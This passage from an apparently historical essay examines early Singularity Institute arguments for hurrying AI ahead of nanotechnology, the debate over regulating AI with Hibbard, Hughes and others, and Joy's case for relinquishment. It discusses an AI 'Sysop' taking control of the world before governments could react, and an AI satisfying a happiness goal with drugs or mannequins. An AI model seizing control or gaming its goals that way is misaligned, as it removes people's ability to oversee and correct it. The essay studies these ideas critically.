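But in the essay Garfinkel quotes, Yudkowsky also argued that civilization has only two stable end states, superintelligence and extinction, and will sooner or later reach one of them. If so, every case of "neither" eventually ends in one or the other. Suppose a fraction *q* of them end in the singularity and the rest in extinction. The total chance of the singularity is then 0.50 + 0.20*q* after the first action and 0.45 + 0.35*q* after the second. The second is better only if *q* is more than a third, no matter how bad extinction is. In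 the Plan, Yudkowsky predicted that without intervention the world would end in nanotechnological war, which implies a low *q* unless later efforts could change the outcome. Someone who holds both views should choose the first action, accepting a higher immediate risk of extinction for a better chance of reaching the singularity now.

Yudkowsky never did this arithmetic in practice. He thought it was enough to get the relative sizes right to within an order of magnitude, and that if small changes in the estimates changed the answer, this was the wrong method for the decision. His own example comes close to failing that test, since a modest shift in *L* or *q* changes the best action. He took from the theory the rule of thumb that an effort matters according to how far it shifts the probabilities, rather than how likely success is overall, which is encouraging to a small group with poor odds.

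### How firm the deadline was

The case for haste depends on a good chance that nanotechnology will arrive early, but not on an exact date. Someone who expects it between 2002 and 2020 still has a reason to finish before 2010. But Yudkowsky had little basis for the early part of that range. Drexler's estimates were for 2013 and 2015, and the only trend Yudkowsky mentioned pointed to 2035. If he had used 2035, his own date for AI would have been fifteen years before nanotechnology, even without hurrying.

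Garfinkel lists this forecast first among his examples of Yudkowsky's dramatic and overconfident predictions, and believes it was a substantial part of the case for founding the Singularity Institute. He acknowledges that he deliberately picked bad examples and that citing such an old essay might be unfair, though he does not consider Yudkowsky's age at the time, twenty, all that young. His criticism of the stated guess of "no later than 2010" is fair, but it is less fair to the probability curve in the Plan, which left an even chance of a later date.

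It was also uncertain whether nanotechnology would lead to extinction. Yudkowsky wrote that he found it difficult to picture how the descent into chaos would go or how any government would react. He expected most of the world's population to become casualties and saw a significant probability that everyone would die. The difference mattered for his purposes because the survivors of a war could try again.

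### Whether anyone could hurry AI

Yudkowsky's models for rapid progress were the Web and Linux, whose programmers largely knew what they were trying to build. He recognised that AI was different, writing that hard work alone rarely produces fundamental breakthroughs and that a superhuman AI would need more genius than any single breakthrough in history. He quoted McCarthy's estimate that AI required "1.7 Einsteins, 2 Maxwells, 5 Faradays, and 0.3 Manhattan projects". More money and volunteers can reliably supply the large-scale effort in that list, but not the exceptional scientists.

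He could still think of AI as something to accelerate because he believed he already had the main ideas. He had published them in 1998 in *Coding a Transhuman AI* and considered them sufficient for the Plan, though he expected to laugh at them in five years. His best evidence that such a machine was possible was Eurisko, a program by the AI researcher Douglas Lenat that discovered its own rules of thumb and did well at tasks from games to circuit design. Yudkowsky regarded it as the only real attempt at an artificial mind. He found this comforting because it meant there was no long history of failure, but it also left almost nothing from which to judge how long the work would take.

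Hardware was another limit. If the best supercomputer was too slow for the seed AI, the institute would have to continue its research until a faster one appeared. Moravec had declined to campaign for a crash project partly for this reason. Tools that made programmers more productive would have been just as useful to nanotechnology designers, so an open AI industry could have brought both the goal and the deadline closer.

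### What haste might add to the danger

In Yudkowsky's example, the possible futures are nanowar, the singularity, or neither. He leaves out a future in which the AI itself turns out badly, and adding one shows how much his argument depends on that omission.

The more dangerous someone thinks nanotechnology is, the more carelessness they can justify in hurrying to build AI first. In an invented example, without hurrying there is a 50% chance that nanotechnology destroys the world first and, if it doesn't, a 10% chance that the AI does. The chance of a good outcome is then 0.5 × 0.9, or 45%. If hurrying cuts the nanotechnology risk to 30%, it is worthwhile as long as the hurried AI has less than about a 36% chance of going wrong, which leaves plenty of room for mistakes. If the nanotechnology risk is instead only 10%, and hurrying cuts it to 6%, the hurried AI must have less than about a 14%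 chance of going wrong, so a small loss of care is enough to make hurrying not worthwhile.

Yudkowsky considered safety but thought the problem was fairly easy. He wanted later versions of the AI to have a well-designed system of goals, with almost all the precautions he would want in a full seed AI, before there was much chance that they would improve themselves out of control. In January 1999 he wrote that a sane AI was mostly a matter of "not doing stupid things", and that if a truck hit him, others could probably build one from his published notes. In the Plan, he described a nightmare in which the institute's directors lost their nerve at the last moment and demanded built-in laws like Asimov's. He wanted whoever understood the AI best to decide, because he thought such a person was unlikely to do anything blatantly suicidal. Because nanotechnology was so dangerous, he thought no one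 was in a position to be picky about what kind of singularity they got.

This confidence was risky because Yudkowsky expected events to move very fast. In the timeline of October 1999, only five hours pass between the AI's breakthrough and the singularity, and for the first hour nobody outside one room knows that anything has happened. Nobody would have time to notice and correct a mistake in the AI's goals. Gubrud, in a paper Yudkowsky had recommended as the best analysis of nanotechnological war, listed artificial general intelligence alongside nanotechnology as something military planners had failed to consider. Yudkowsky suspected that putting AI into every computer could be nearly as bad as nanotechnology. He later changed his mind about much of this, and on his website he describes everything he dated 2002 or earlier as completely obsolete.

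The Plan gave another reason to hurry that did not depend on nanotechnology. About 150,000 people die every day, and Yudkowsky expected a successful singularity to end these deaths. On that view, a one-year delay means about 55 million more deaths. But some six billion people were alive in 2000, and an AI that went wrong could kill all of them. One percent of six billion is 60 million, so even counting only people already living, a year's delay would save more lives in expectation than it lost if it made such a disaster one percentage point less likely.

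## The Singularity Institute's case against regulation, and Bill Hibbard's reply

Yudkowsky's Plan left very little time to pass laws, persuade universities or win over the public. But he also had objections to these approaches that would have applied equally if he had expected AI in 2100. His fullest account of these objections, a policy chapter published in 2001, relies on Moore's law but gives no year for AI or nanotechnology.

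### "Don't meddle"

In the Plan, Yudkowsky listed rules for anyone trying to influence the future. One of them, which he called Clemmensen's law, holds that the existing system is good enough to reach the singularity. Minor reforms would hardly change the date, and radical ones would probably delay it because of the upheaval, even if the new system was more efficient. Yudkowsky shortened this to "Don't meddle", and warned people against getting sidetracked into problems of sociology or politics, however enthusiastic or indignant they felt.

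Under this rule, only the date of the singularity matters. A reform that delayed the singularity by five years and made it much safer would count as a mistake, so the rule makes sense only to someone who thinks delay is very harmful. Yudkowsky did, because he expected nanotechnological weapons by about 2010.

He also wanted to keep politics out because he thought the deepest questions about the singularity were ultimately "engineering questions", and that putting them to a vote would do harm even if all the voters were singularitarians. Engineers might make mistakes, but once people regarded the AI's goals as political, the institute's directors, the government and every television commentator could claim a say. He wanted the institute to publish its code and accounts, and to let staff leave and continue the work elsewhere if the directors interfered. These measures would have limited the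 directors' power over the engineers without protecting people outside the project from the engineers.

He hoped to reach the singularity without it ever becoming a public policy issue, though he doubted this was possible. He expected many people to react badly to the idea. A main reason he dropped his plan to use volunteers' computers was that it would have been a tempting target for regulators. He wanted singularitarians to oppose any attempt to regulate AI development and to be prepared to avoid any regulations that passed.

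Yudkowsky doubted the quality of academic AI, not its speed. He thought the field was still crippled by ideas from the 1950s, when researchers needed to believe that programs on very weak computers showed intelligence. He expected to find more of the talent he needed among cognitive scientists and programmers. He thought academic AI might have some geniuses, but he was not sure that telling the field about the project would be worth the controversy. He believed he already had the main ideas and could do without their help.

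### A request to hold the horses

In April 2001 Yudkowsky (2001), in *"Friendly AI" appears at last!*, announced a draft of a long paper on how to build a reliably benevolent AI, which the institute called Friendly AI. The draft already included the policy chapter. Twelve days later Eugene Leitl, another mailing-list subscriber, objected to the whole project. He expected AIs to be powerful, to grow exponentially and to have agendas of their own, and he thought even a small but real chance of catastrophe made building them a monumentally bad idea. He asked people to "just hold the horses until we're ready", but didn't insist on giving up AI for good, as Bill Joy had proposed for several technologies the year before.

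Yudkowsky answered that nobody can eliminate existential risks, meaning those that threaten humanity's survival or its whole future, so people should try to minimise them. He compared a fixed 20% risk with a gamble that has a 1% chance of removing all risk and a 99% chance of leaving a 60% risk, for a total risk of 0.99 × 60%, or about 59%. He thought people who could not tolerate any existential risk would choose the gamble because it offered some hope of escaping risk entirely. Leitl had asked whether waiting was too much to ask. Yudkowsky said it was, unless Leitl could explain why slowing down would reduce the risk, and do so in as much detail as Yudkowsky had explained why it would increase it.

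The arithmetic is correct, but Yudkowsky invented the numbers, and the answer depends on them. If an attempt to stop AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise leaves a 60% risk, it is better than accepting a 20% risk only if (1 − *s*) × 60% is less than 20%, so *s* must be more than two-thirds. If a failed attempt leaves only a 25% risk, *s* must be more than 20%. The example also leaves out Leitl's proposal to wait, learn more and then go ahead at a lower risk. Yudkowsky explained in the policy chapter why he thought waiting would not help.

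### What should come before what

Yudkowsky (2001) published the finished version of the chapter in June, in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*. He began by comparing the progress of Friendly AI with that of other technologies. He argued that AI was unusual because engineers could give it a conscience. A Friendly AI doing research on nanotechnology could work on defences and refuse to design weapons. A far more powerful one might become a "Sysop", something like an operating system for the solar system, which would stop people from attacking one another. Nanotechnology would help much less in making AI safe, so he concluded that AI should be developed first.

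To put this argument in symbols, let *a* be the chance of surviving AI if it arrives first and *a*′ the chance if it arrives second, and let *n* and *n*′ be the same chances for nanotechnology. The chance of surviving both is then *a* × *n*′ if AI comes first and *n* × *a*′ if nanotechnology does. The table shows two invented cases. In both, a Sysop makes nanotechnology perfectly safe, and the extra time before AI raises the chance of surviving it from 60% to 80%.

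| Chance of surviving nanotechnology if it comes first | Surviving both, AI first | Surviving both, nanotechnology first |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 40% |
| 90% | 60% | 72% |

If nanotechnology is already fairly safe, even a perfect Sysop can't make it much safer, and the time is better spent making AI safer. The argument for developing AI first therefore holds only if nanotechnology is very dangerous or if waiting would do little to make AI safer.

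Yudkowsky thought waiting would make AI more dangerous because computing power was growing. He pictured the intelligence researchers need to build an AI as a falling line, instead of the usual rising curve of computing power. The line starts far above human ability and falls as computers improve, and AI arrives when it reaches the level of the best research team. Twenty years later he used much the same idea to argue against Moravec's predicted dates.

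Faster computers make AI easier to build, but he did not think they make it easier to work out how to build a Friendly one, because that takes understanding. If AI arrives when it is only just possible, its builders will have to be exceptional, and he hoped they could also make it Friendly. Later, any good programmer might be able to build an AI. With a single computer a thousand times as powerful as the brain, or a global network a million times as powerful, someone might even create one by accident.

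This argument for haste requires computers to keep improving, but it doesn't depend on a date, because the danger is the same whether AI first becomes possible in 2005 or in 2050. Its weakness is that a delay also allows time for safety research. Yudkowsky himself expected to improve his theory of Friendliness "with time and experience". Whether a delay helps depends on how quickly that theory improves compared with how quickly AI becomes easier to build, and he estimated neither rate. His argument is a good reason to begin safety research early, which can be done without hurrying the rest of the work.

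Yudkowsky also considered whether careless projects would overtake careful ones. He estimated that making an AI Friendly should take at most a tenth as much programming as the rest of the AI, so a careful project would lose little time. Vinge had expected safety rules to make a machine less competitive, but Yudkowsky thought this would become a serious problem only when computing power was so abundant that researchers could evolve AIs instead of designing them. Friendliness would be harder to achieve that way, and a project that ignored it would finish first. He guessed that humanity might then survive ten leading projects but not a hundred. For example, if each had a 5% chance of ignoring Friendliness, the chance that none did would be 60% with ten projects and 0.6% with a hundred.

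That seems to be a reason to license a small number of projects. But Yudkowsky thought that if governments outlawed AI research, or the public came to see it as irresponsible, the leading project would be more likely to belong to a fringe group or a rogue state that cared less about safety.

Public opinion could also change which technology came first. Approval would bring money to AI, especially to nonprofits that depend on donations. Disapproval would slow AI research but hardly affect the growth of computing power, so more powerful computers would be available by the time someone built an AI. It would also hurt the reputation of all AI, including Friendly AI. Yudkowsky concluded that Friendly AI should arrive shortly after AI first became computationally feasible.

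### Regulation, relinquishment and selective support

Yudkowsky relied on researchers because he expected the most advanced projects to have the brightest people, who would also be best able to make an AI Friendly. He thought that if Congress or a committee took over, it would enforce whichever rules sounded most plausible. Every proposal he had heard was for a supposedly "unbreakable" or "nonremovable" feature, like Asimov's laws. He wanted an AI that could revise its own goals as it came to understand what its programmers had meant, and he expected regulators to see that ability as a loophole.

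He argued that a review board could do some good if it were more competent than at least one of the leading projects, even if it understood the theory no better than the average researcher. But it would also impose its ideas on all the other projects, and he thought the harm would probably outweigh the benefit.

He also doubted that anyone could enforce a good rule. An inspector might be able to confirm that a program contained certain structures, but not that its programmers had been honest with themselves about their reasons. He compared this to a law requiring modular code, which is divided into well-separated parts. Programmers who didn't understand the idea would write code that only looked modular. He did not believe any law could both be objectively verifiable in court and guarantee a Friendly AI. This is a demanding standard, since a law can reduce a danger without guaranteeing safety.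 He preferred informal pressure from people able to judge a project for themselves.

His trust in researchers also conflicts with what he wrote about computing power. He admitted that once computers were powerful enough, money might matter more than intelligence in determining which project led. The leading project would then no longer need the brightest researchers, and humanity's safety would depend on how widely AI developers had accepted a workable theory of Friendliness. Relying on the best researchers is therefore much more reasonable if AI arrives soon after it becomes possible.

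Yudkowsky rejected relinquishment because no "we" existed that could carry it out. Even if the United States and most other nations banned AI, computers would keep improving, which would put AI within reach of countries that ignored the ban, then of smaller groups, and finally of a lone programmer in a basement. He wanted to see the world give up nuclear weapons, which have few if any civilian uses, before he would believe in a worldwide halt to computing. Vinge had left open who would break a ban that every government was enforcing. With cheap computing, small groups or individuals could. A ban might therefore not last forever, but one that lasted thirty years could still be useful if people spent the time on safety.

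He thinks a failed campaign for relinquishment would also do harm, by driving AI projects out of public view and making it harder to spread ideas about Friendliness. The campaign's supporters probably wouldn't notice the harm, because they would not have planned for failure.

Yudkowsky favoured selective support, which means choosing the technology one prefers and trying to speed it up. A small group can do this at once, whereas a campaign for a law achieves nothing until it has enough political power to pass one. This was also the institute's strategy, and he recommended supporting the institute as one way to follow it. Selective support could also mean funding research on Friendliness without building AI, but Yudkowsky treated the safety research and the AI project as one thing to speed up.

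### Which reasons needed a near date

The table sorts Yudkowsky's main reasons by whether they depend on AI or nanotechnology arriving soon.

| Reason | Does it need a near date? |
|---|---|
| Political reform would delay the singularity | Yes, because delay is costly only if another danger is close |
| AI should arrive before nanotechnology | Partly: it needs nanotechnology to be about as close as AI, in whatever decade |
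| Cheaper computing will let less capable people build AI | No, but computing must keep improving |
| Some country or group would ignore a ban | No |
| Legislators would choose unworkable rules | No |
| Inspectors could not verify that an AI was Friendly | No |
| Politicians and the public would interfere with the engineers | No |
| Academic AI was working from outdated ideas | No |

Some of the arguments against regulation don't depend on a near singularity, but a near one strengthens them. Yudkowsky wrote that Congress might conceivably acquire an excellent grasp of the theory, but that he would like to see this happen before making plans that relied on it. That was a sensible precaution if only five or ten years were available. Having fifty years would not have answered his objections, but it would have allowed time to educate legislators and perhaps to develop tests that inspectors could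 use.

### Hibbard's critique

Congress was already discussing some of the technologies that worried the institute. Kurzweil testified at the hearing recorded in the House Science Committee's *The Societal Implications of Nanotechnology* (2003). When the committee returned to the subject, two of its members, Brad Sherman and Chris Bell, worried about swarms of self-replicating robots, according to The Hill's *Will nanotech control us, or can it be controlled?* (2003).

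Two days after that report, Bill Hibbard, of the University of Wisconsin's Space Science and Engineering Center, posted a critique of the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI) to two mailing lists. In *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI*, Hibbard (2003) called the institute's neglect of politics "a fundamental error". He agreed that individual researchers would have the breakthrough ideas, and that many of them would want AI to benefit everyone. But he argued that the most dangerous AIs would run on $5 billion computers, not on a researcher's $5,000 desktop, and that the owners of those computers would decide what the AIs valued. Corporations would choose profit, and governments would choose political and military power. He thought only a strong public movement could force them to protect everyone's interests, by demanding regulation and an agency to monitor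 AI development and enforce the rules.

Hibbard also objected that the institute's guidelines left words such as "valid" and "good" undefined. An organisation could claim to follow the guidelines while giving its AI whatever values it liked.

Yudkowsky replied the next day without mentioning a date. He thought few people wanted to destroy the world on purpose, and that the real danger was someone doing it by accident. Anyone who knew how to give an AI a chosen set of values could give it values that fairly represented humanity, and he found it hard to believe that someone who understood the subject so deeply would want to do anything else. People without that understanding would lose control of the AI, whatever values they had intended. Fighting over the AI's values was therefore "fighting over who gets to commit suicide". He thought no guidelines he wrote could make a project safe unless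 its researchers understood the subject well enough to have written them.

This reply depends on the claim that people who understand how to control an AI's values will be generous, which is not obvious. A company could also employ people with that understanding but leave the final decision to its executives. Yudkowsky answered the point about wealthy organisations by saying that his institute was a nonprofit and that he was not for sale at any price, but this did not address other projects.

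He conceded that if powerful organisations owned AIs that had large social effects but could not rapidly improve themselves, he might "write it off as ordinary politics". He was worried about a hard takeoff, which would leave society no time to react.

Hibbard replied that he had never said safe AI would be easy. He wrote that Americans expected government employees to judge whether nuclear power stations were safe, and had stopped building new ones because of their doubts. He said regulation might fail, but without a successful political movement unsafe AI was "a sure thing". He gave no calculation for this, and neither had Yudkowsky for his 60% risk.

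### How long the public would have to react

Goertzel suggested that the disagreement was mainly about the speed of the takeoff. If AI improved gradually, regulation and careful peer review might help, but a sudden takeoff would leave little opportunity for either. In his response, Hibbard agreed that timing mattered. He thought the first intelligent machines could be decades away, because researchers had made no real progress in connecting an AI's words and reasoning to experience. After that, he expected years or even decades to pass before the singularity, since a superintelligent machine would also need experience to develop good judgement.

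Hibbard thought that regulating the AI research of 2003 would be counterproductive. He expected political pressure for regulation to come when machines began to surprise people with their intelligence. He conceded that regulation would be too late if the singularity followed so quickly that nobody could respond. His case therefore needed a long interval between the first intelligent machines and the singularity, and depended less on when those machines arrived. Someone who expected AI in 2010 could agree with him if they also expected a slow takeoff, but a takeoff lasting a few hours would undermine his case even if AI did not arrive until 2060.

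Hibbard also answered the argument that regulation would let careless projects win. He argued that outlaw projects would have to hide their computers and staff, while a government could spend enormous sums on safe AI. The American federal budget was then about $2.3 trillion a year, and he could imagine a public project on a comparable scale once voters became frightened. He admitted that regulation might slightly increase the chance of a nanotechnological attack, but considered that a smaller danger than unregulated AI. He called the possibility that some countries would not regulate AI "a disturbing problem" and hoped that democracies would be richer and more cooperative by then.

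### A draft law

Yudkowsky then asked for one rule, specific enough to enforce, that would improve the chances of a safe singularity if a government tried to enforce it. He said no previous supporter of regulation had been able to provide one.

Hibbard drafted one. It would apply to any machine that learned and could perform at least *N* operations per second, and he suggested 10¹⁵ for *N*. Its only initial goal would have to be human happiness, as measured by a program trained to recognise happiness in faces, voices and body language. He proposed several ways to enforce this:

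- Only a government project, modelled on the Manhattan Project, could build such machines. A less strict version would license private projects and place inspectors in their design teams.
- Chips above a thousandth or a ten-thousandth of *N* would detect when someone had combined them into large clusters, and would stop working without an inspection certificate.
- Police would look for the large computers and expert designers that an illegal project needed, and would recruit informers.
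- Treaties would ban military use of these machines and set up international inspection, as for nuclear technology.

Hibbard's threshold came from the same kind of reasoning as the hardware dates. At 10¹⁵ operations per second, it lies between Moravec's and Kurzweil's estimates for the brain. His example of the kind of facility where AI would probably appear was a Japanese supercomputer running at 4 × 10¹³ operations per second. At one doubling every 18 months, such machines would have reached his threshold in about seven years. He also recognised that the threshold might be too high, since an AI project might reach human-level intelligence with only 10¹¹ operations per second. In that case an ordinary chip would be enough, and his controls would miss the project.

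Yudkowsky replied that an AI could satisfy the goal by giving everyone a euphoric drug or by making vast numbers of tiny mannequins with happy expressions. He argued that the goal would seem to work until the AI was powerful enough to replace people, and by then it would be too late. Hibbard responded that an intelligent machine would look beyond immediate signals and learn that long-term happiness comes from family, freedom, health and meaningful work. He wrote that his wife's happy voice pleased him, but he had never considered replacing her with a doll and a tape recording.

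Yudkowsky had the stronger argument in this exchange. A more intelligent machine would better predict what would produce the signals it was trained to seek, but it would not necessarily prefer happy people to convincing imitations. His objection also supports his warning that lawmakers would adopt rules that sounded plausible. Hibbard had thought about the subject far more than most legislators, yet the first rule he wrote might have been fatal. But the objection does not apply to the licences, inspectors and limits on computing power. A government could use all of them to enforce a better rule, or to keep the number of projects small while researchers looked for one.

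By this point they were also arguing about democracy. Yudkowsky wrote that there was "no divine right of democracy" and that Congress could not understand how little it knew. Samantha Atkins, another participant in the discussion, doubted that the public deserved any authority over the matter, arguing that most Americans believed in demons and could not find Iraq on a map. Hibbard thought both messages showed contempt for ordinary people. They reminded him of his debates with Marxists in the 1960s and 1970s, and he warned that such movements always cause misery when they gain power. He told readers to decide for themselves whether to trust their elected representatives or the institute.

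When the institute proposed a newer theory of Friendliness, Hibbard (2005), in *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory*, considered it an improvement but complained that it still discounted politics before the singularity. In May 2006, three days before the first Singularity Summit at Stanford, he sent *a question for Eliezer Yudkowsky* (Hibbard, 2006) to an address for inquiries there. He asked whether the institute intended to build AI before anyone else and have it take over the world before governments could react. If not, he wanted to know how anyone would enforce the institute's design without government action. Yudkowsky had come close to answering yes to the first question in 2001, when he thought it likely that a Friendly AI would become a Sysop, though he had added that this decision belonged to the AI and not to its programmers.

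### James Hughes at the 2007 Summit

James Hughes, a sociologist who directed the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, made a similar case for politics at the Singularity Institute's own conference in September 2007. He believed that machines more intelligent than people were very likely within fifty years and probably very dangerous. In *Waiting for the Great Leap…Forward?*, Hughes (2007) joked that he had no "super duper calculations" to support this and had probably believed it since he was twelve.

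Hughes thought a religious pattern had distorted the movement's judgement. He said its members admitted that the singularity might be a catastrophe, yet wanted to proceed at full speed, trusting a few people in a computer laboratory to make it turn out well. He contrasted this with the fear of nuclear war, which had led people to try diplomacy, arms control and international policing. His charge of inconsistency is only partly fair, because the Plan argued for hurrying on the grounds that nanotechnology was a worse danger. Hughes did not discuss whether that danger was close or severe.

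Hughes wanted people concerned about AI to join existing policy debates. His example from that week was the Storm Worm, malware that had reportedly infected up to two million computers and attacked researchers who tried to examine it. He had looked for cybersecurity experts considering future threats from AI and found very few. He also pointed to the Wassenaar Arrangement of 1996, in which about 40 countries had agreed to restrict trade in weapons and in technologies with military uses, including supercomputers and some software. He said the officials who negotiated such agreements needed to hear about future dangers.

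Hughes suggested requiring a licence to use dangerous AI capabilities, just as drivers need one for a car. He thought that perhaps only governments should own superintelligent machines above a certain level, as with nuclear weapons, and that some technology might need to be banned. He also thought that delaying the singularity might sometimes be the better choice. He did not explain how governments would enforce any of this. He thought an international force able to detect and stop dangerous AIs would probably need powerful AIs of its own, and he was not sure that people could control those either, a problem he compared to a soldier taking an elephant into battle.

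## Bill Joy's 2030 and the case for stopping

Yudkowsky wanted to build a superhuman AI before anyone could fight a war with nanotechnology. Three months after he published the Plan, Bill Joy described many of the same dangers in *Why the future doesn't need us*, an essay for *Wired* magazine, but concluded that people should relinquish technologies that are too dangerous (Joy, 2000). Joy was chief scientist of Sun Microsystems and had helped design three microprocessor architectures, so he was not opposed to technology in general.

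### How Joy arrived at 2030

Joy came to the subject through Kurzweil. In the autumn of 1998 both men spoke at a technology conference, and they met in the hotel bar, where Kurzweil was arguing with the philosopher John Searle about whether robots could be conscious. Joy had always thought of intelligent robots as science fiction and was surprised to hear someone he respected describe them as a near-term possibility. Kurzweil gave him part of the unpublished *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. Joy was most troubled by a passage it quoted from Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs had killed three people. The passage described people drifting into such dependence on machines that turning them off would amount to suicide. Joy considered Kaczynski criminally insane but saw some merit in the reasoning.

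Joy took his date from the hardware trend. Until 1999 he expected Moore's law to end around 2010, when chips would begin to reach physical limits. That summer the physicist Brosl Hasslacher told him that molecular electronics, which uses individual molecules as circuit elements, was now practical. Joy therefore extended the trend to 2030, when he expected machines a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000. That increase would take about twenty doublings, or one every 18 months for thirty years.

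Joy gave no estimate of the brain's computing power, but Moravec and Kurzweil did. A good computer in 2000 performed about 10⁹ operations per second, so the machines Joy predicted for 2030 would perform about 10¹⁵. That is ten times Moravec's estimate and a twentieth of the one Kurzweil published in 2001. At Joy's rate of improvement, computers would match the brain's computing power in about 2025 on Moravec's estimate and 2036 on Kurzweil's.

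Joy said much less about software. He had spent twenty years trying to make computers reliable, with limited success, and this convinced him that a future full of intelligent machines would probably go worse than its enthusiasts imagined. Vinge had concluded from the same difficulty that people might never manage to write the software. Joy did not explain why programmers who struggled to make simple things work would be able to build an intelligent robot by 2030.

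### Machines that copy themselves

Joy feared genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics because all three could produce things that copy themselves. A bomb explodes only once, but a machine that copies itself, and whose copies do the same, becomes more than a billion machines after thirty rounds of doubling. Genetic engineers might release a plague, by accident or on purpose, and nanotechnologists might release grey goo. An intelligent robot might build improved copies of itself, and Joy thought it "only a small step" from there to a robot species that could displace people.

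He also worried about who would have these technologies. Nuclear weapons had required rare materials and closely guarded information, and biological and chemical weapons had usually required large programmes. Joy thought knowledge alone would be enough to misuse the new technologies, which would put them within reach of small groups and even individuals. Companies were developing them for profit, so he expected competition to drive their development.

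Joy's date of 2030 applies only to robots. He thought the breakthrough to molecular nanotechnology was quite likely within twenty years, and genetic engineering was already far along. If computing power had stopped growing in 2010, he would still have had a reason to fear an engineered plague. However, the news about molecular electronics led him to expect Moore's law to hold for longer and also changed his view of nanotechnology. Physicists had earlier persuaded him that nanotechnology might not work, or not soon, but Hasslacher convinced him otherwise.

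When Joy first read Drexler's *Engines of Creation* in the 1980s, it made him feel calm. If nanotechnology was going to solve most problems, he saw little point in staying up all night to solve them himself. When he reread the book in 1999, he was dismayed by how much of its section on dangers he had forgotten.

### What Joy wanted people to give up

Joy settled on relinquishment by ruling out the alternatives. Some people proposed colonising space, but that would leave most of humanity behind, and the dangers might follow the colonists. Drexler had proposed a shield of defensive nanomachines, a kind of immune system for the living world. Joy thought the shield might attack the living world itself, as an immune system sometimes attacks the body, and that nobody could build adequate defences in time.

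Joy found his best precedent in biological weapons. The United States had given them up unilaterally after realising that they were hard to invent but easy to copy, so developing them would only arm its enemies. International conventions followed, on biological weapons in 1972 and chemical weapons in 1993. The reasoning applies well to self-replicating machines. But the 1972 convention had no inspection system, and the Soviet Union secretly went on developing biological weapons after signing it. The precedent also involved governments giving up weapons, whereas Joy wanted companies to give up research that might make them rich.

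Joy acknowledged that a ban would be hard to verify. Forbidden work in these fields looks much like permitted work, so inspectors would struggle to tell them apart. He expected verification to require inspections on an unprecedented scale, both online and in laboratories. Companies would have to reveal trade secrets, perhaps in return for new legal protection of their inventions, and everyone would lose some privacy. Scientists and engineers would adopt a code of conduct like the Hippocratic oath and report colleagues who broke it, even if doing so harmed them greatly.

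Joy's urgency came largely from the history of the atomic bomb. Robert Oppenheimer and his colleagues started work because they feared Hitler would get the bomb first, but they continued after Germany surrendered. Joy attributed this mainly to momentum, and the example is a warning to anyone who starts a race to beat a particular enemy. In 1946 the United Nations received a plan for international control of atomic energy but never adopted it, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949. The Pugwash conferences, where scientists discuss arms control, began in 1957, which Joy considered about fifteen years too late.

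Joy thought the last chance to assert control was "rapidly approaching", though he gave no year for it. The breakthrough to self-replication might come as suddenly as the cloning of a mammal had, so a forecast of 2030 did not mean people could wait until 2029. He was taking modest steps himself, having raised the subject at two Aspen Institute events and proposed that the American Academy of Arts and Sciences take it up.

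### Kurzweil's narrower relinquishment

Kurzweil (2000), in *Promise + Peril*, thought that self-replicating nanomachines were at least one decade away and probably more than two, close to Joy's estimate. The two disagreed about how much research to give up.

Kurzweil thought that nobody could abandon nanotechnology as a whole, because it was the result of miniaturisation throughout industry and not a single project. He thought a ban would drive the work underground, leave terrorists and other irresponsible people with a monopoly on the expertise, and stop research that might cure cancer. He proposed giving up only particular designs. One example was the Foresight Institute's proposed guideline that nanotechnologists should not develop machines that could copy themselves in a natural environment. Another precaution was the "broadcast architecture" of the nanotechnologist Ralph Merkle, in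 which a machine has to obtain the instructions for copying itself from a secure central computer. Kurzweil also wanted regulators, defensive technologies and police surveillance.

Joy and Kurzweil may have disagreed less than Kurzweil suggested. Joy had written of limiting "certain kinds of knowledge" and thought that rice engineered to contain vitamin A was probably a good thing. But he never listed what he would prohibit, so it was reasonable for Kurzweil to fear a broad ban.

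A narrow ban does less harm to useful research but is similarly hard to enforce. Terrorists who would work secretly on forbidden nanotechnology could also ignore a guideline or build a machine that carried its own instructions. Kurzweil quoted Kaczynski's claim that society cannot keep the good parts of technology and discard the bad, and agreed that the benefits and risks were deeply entangled. If they are entangled closely enough, people can't separate the dangerous designs from the useful ones.

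Kurzweil pointed to computer viruses as a reassuring example. They copy themselves, but the damage they had done was worth less than 0.1% of the benefits of computers and networks. He admitted that they rarely kill anyone, but argued that people would respond far more intensely to a lethal threat. His figure is an average over many failures from which people recovered, so we can infer little from it about the likelihood of what worried Joy, a single failure from which nobody would recover.

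### What Brown and Duguid thought the forecasts left out

John Seely Brown, chief scientist of Xerox, and Paul Duguid, a researcher in social and cultural studies at Berkeley, questioned the forecasts themselves. In *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists*, Brown and Duguid (2000) accused futurists of counting "1, 2, 3 . . . a million", that is, of assuming that once someone has taken the first step, the rest are trivial. Nanotechnology existed almost entirely as computer simulations, and nobody had set out a detailed route from simulations to working machines.

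In *Don't Count Society Out*, Brown and Duguid (2001) thought futurists also ignored everything except the technology. In the 1950s, enthusiasts expected a nuclear power plant in every home. Brown and Duguid added that as late as 1974, experts predicted some 4,000 American nuclear plants by the end of the century. The country ended up with about 100. Protesters, regulators, rival energy producers and unexpected technical problems all slowed the industry. Genetically modified crops looked just as unstoppable in the late 1990s, until consumers and activists turned against them. One company earned less than $1 million from licensing a modified corn called StarLink, then faced costs of hundreds of millions when the corn contaminated other grain.

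These cases are also evidence against Vinge's claim that competition makes it impossible to hold back a profitable technology. But nuclear plants are large and easy to find, and part of the opposition to them came from accidents, at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, that left people alive to learn from them. Joy feared technologies that a small group could use in secret, and accidents that nobody would survive.

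Brown and Duguid answered the fear of self-replication more directly, arguing that nothing copies itself without a suitable environment. An invasive seaweed, for example, was spreading off the coasts of France and California because it had found a habitat without predators. Merkle had observed that artificial replicators worked only in carefully controlled conditions, so people could limit them by controlling those conditions. This is a good reason to doubt that a laboratory machine would escape and consume the world by accident, but it is less reassuring about engineered diseases, which start from organisms that already thrive outside the laboratory.

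They relied partly on the limits of AI at the time, writing that computer science was almost as far as ever from a machine with the language skills of a five-year-old. That point no longer holds, but their argument about replication does not depend on it.

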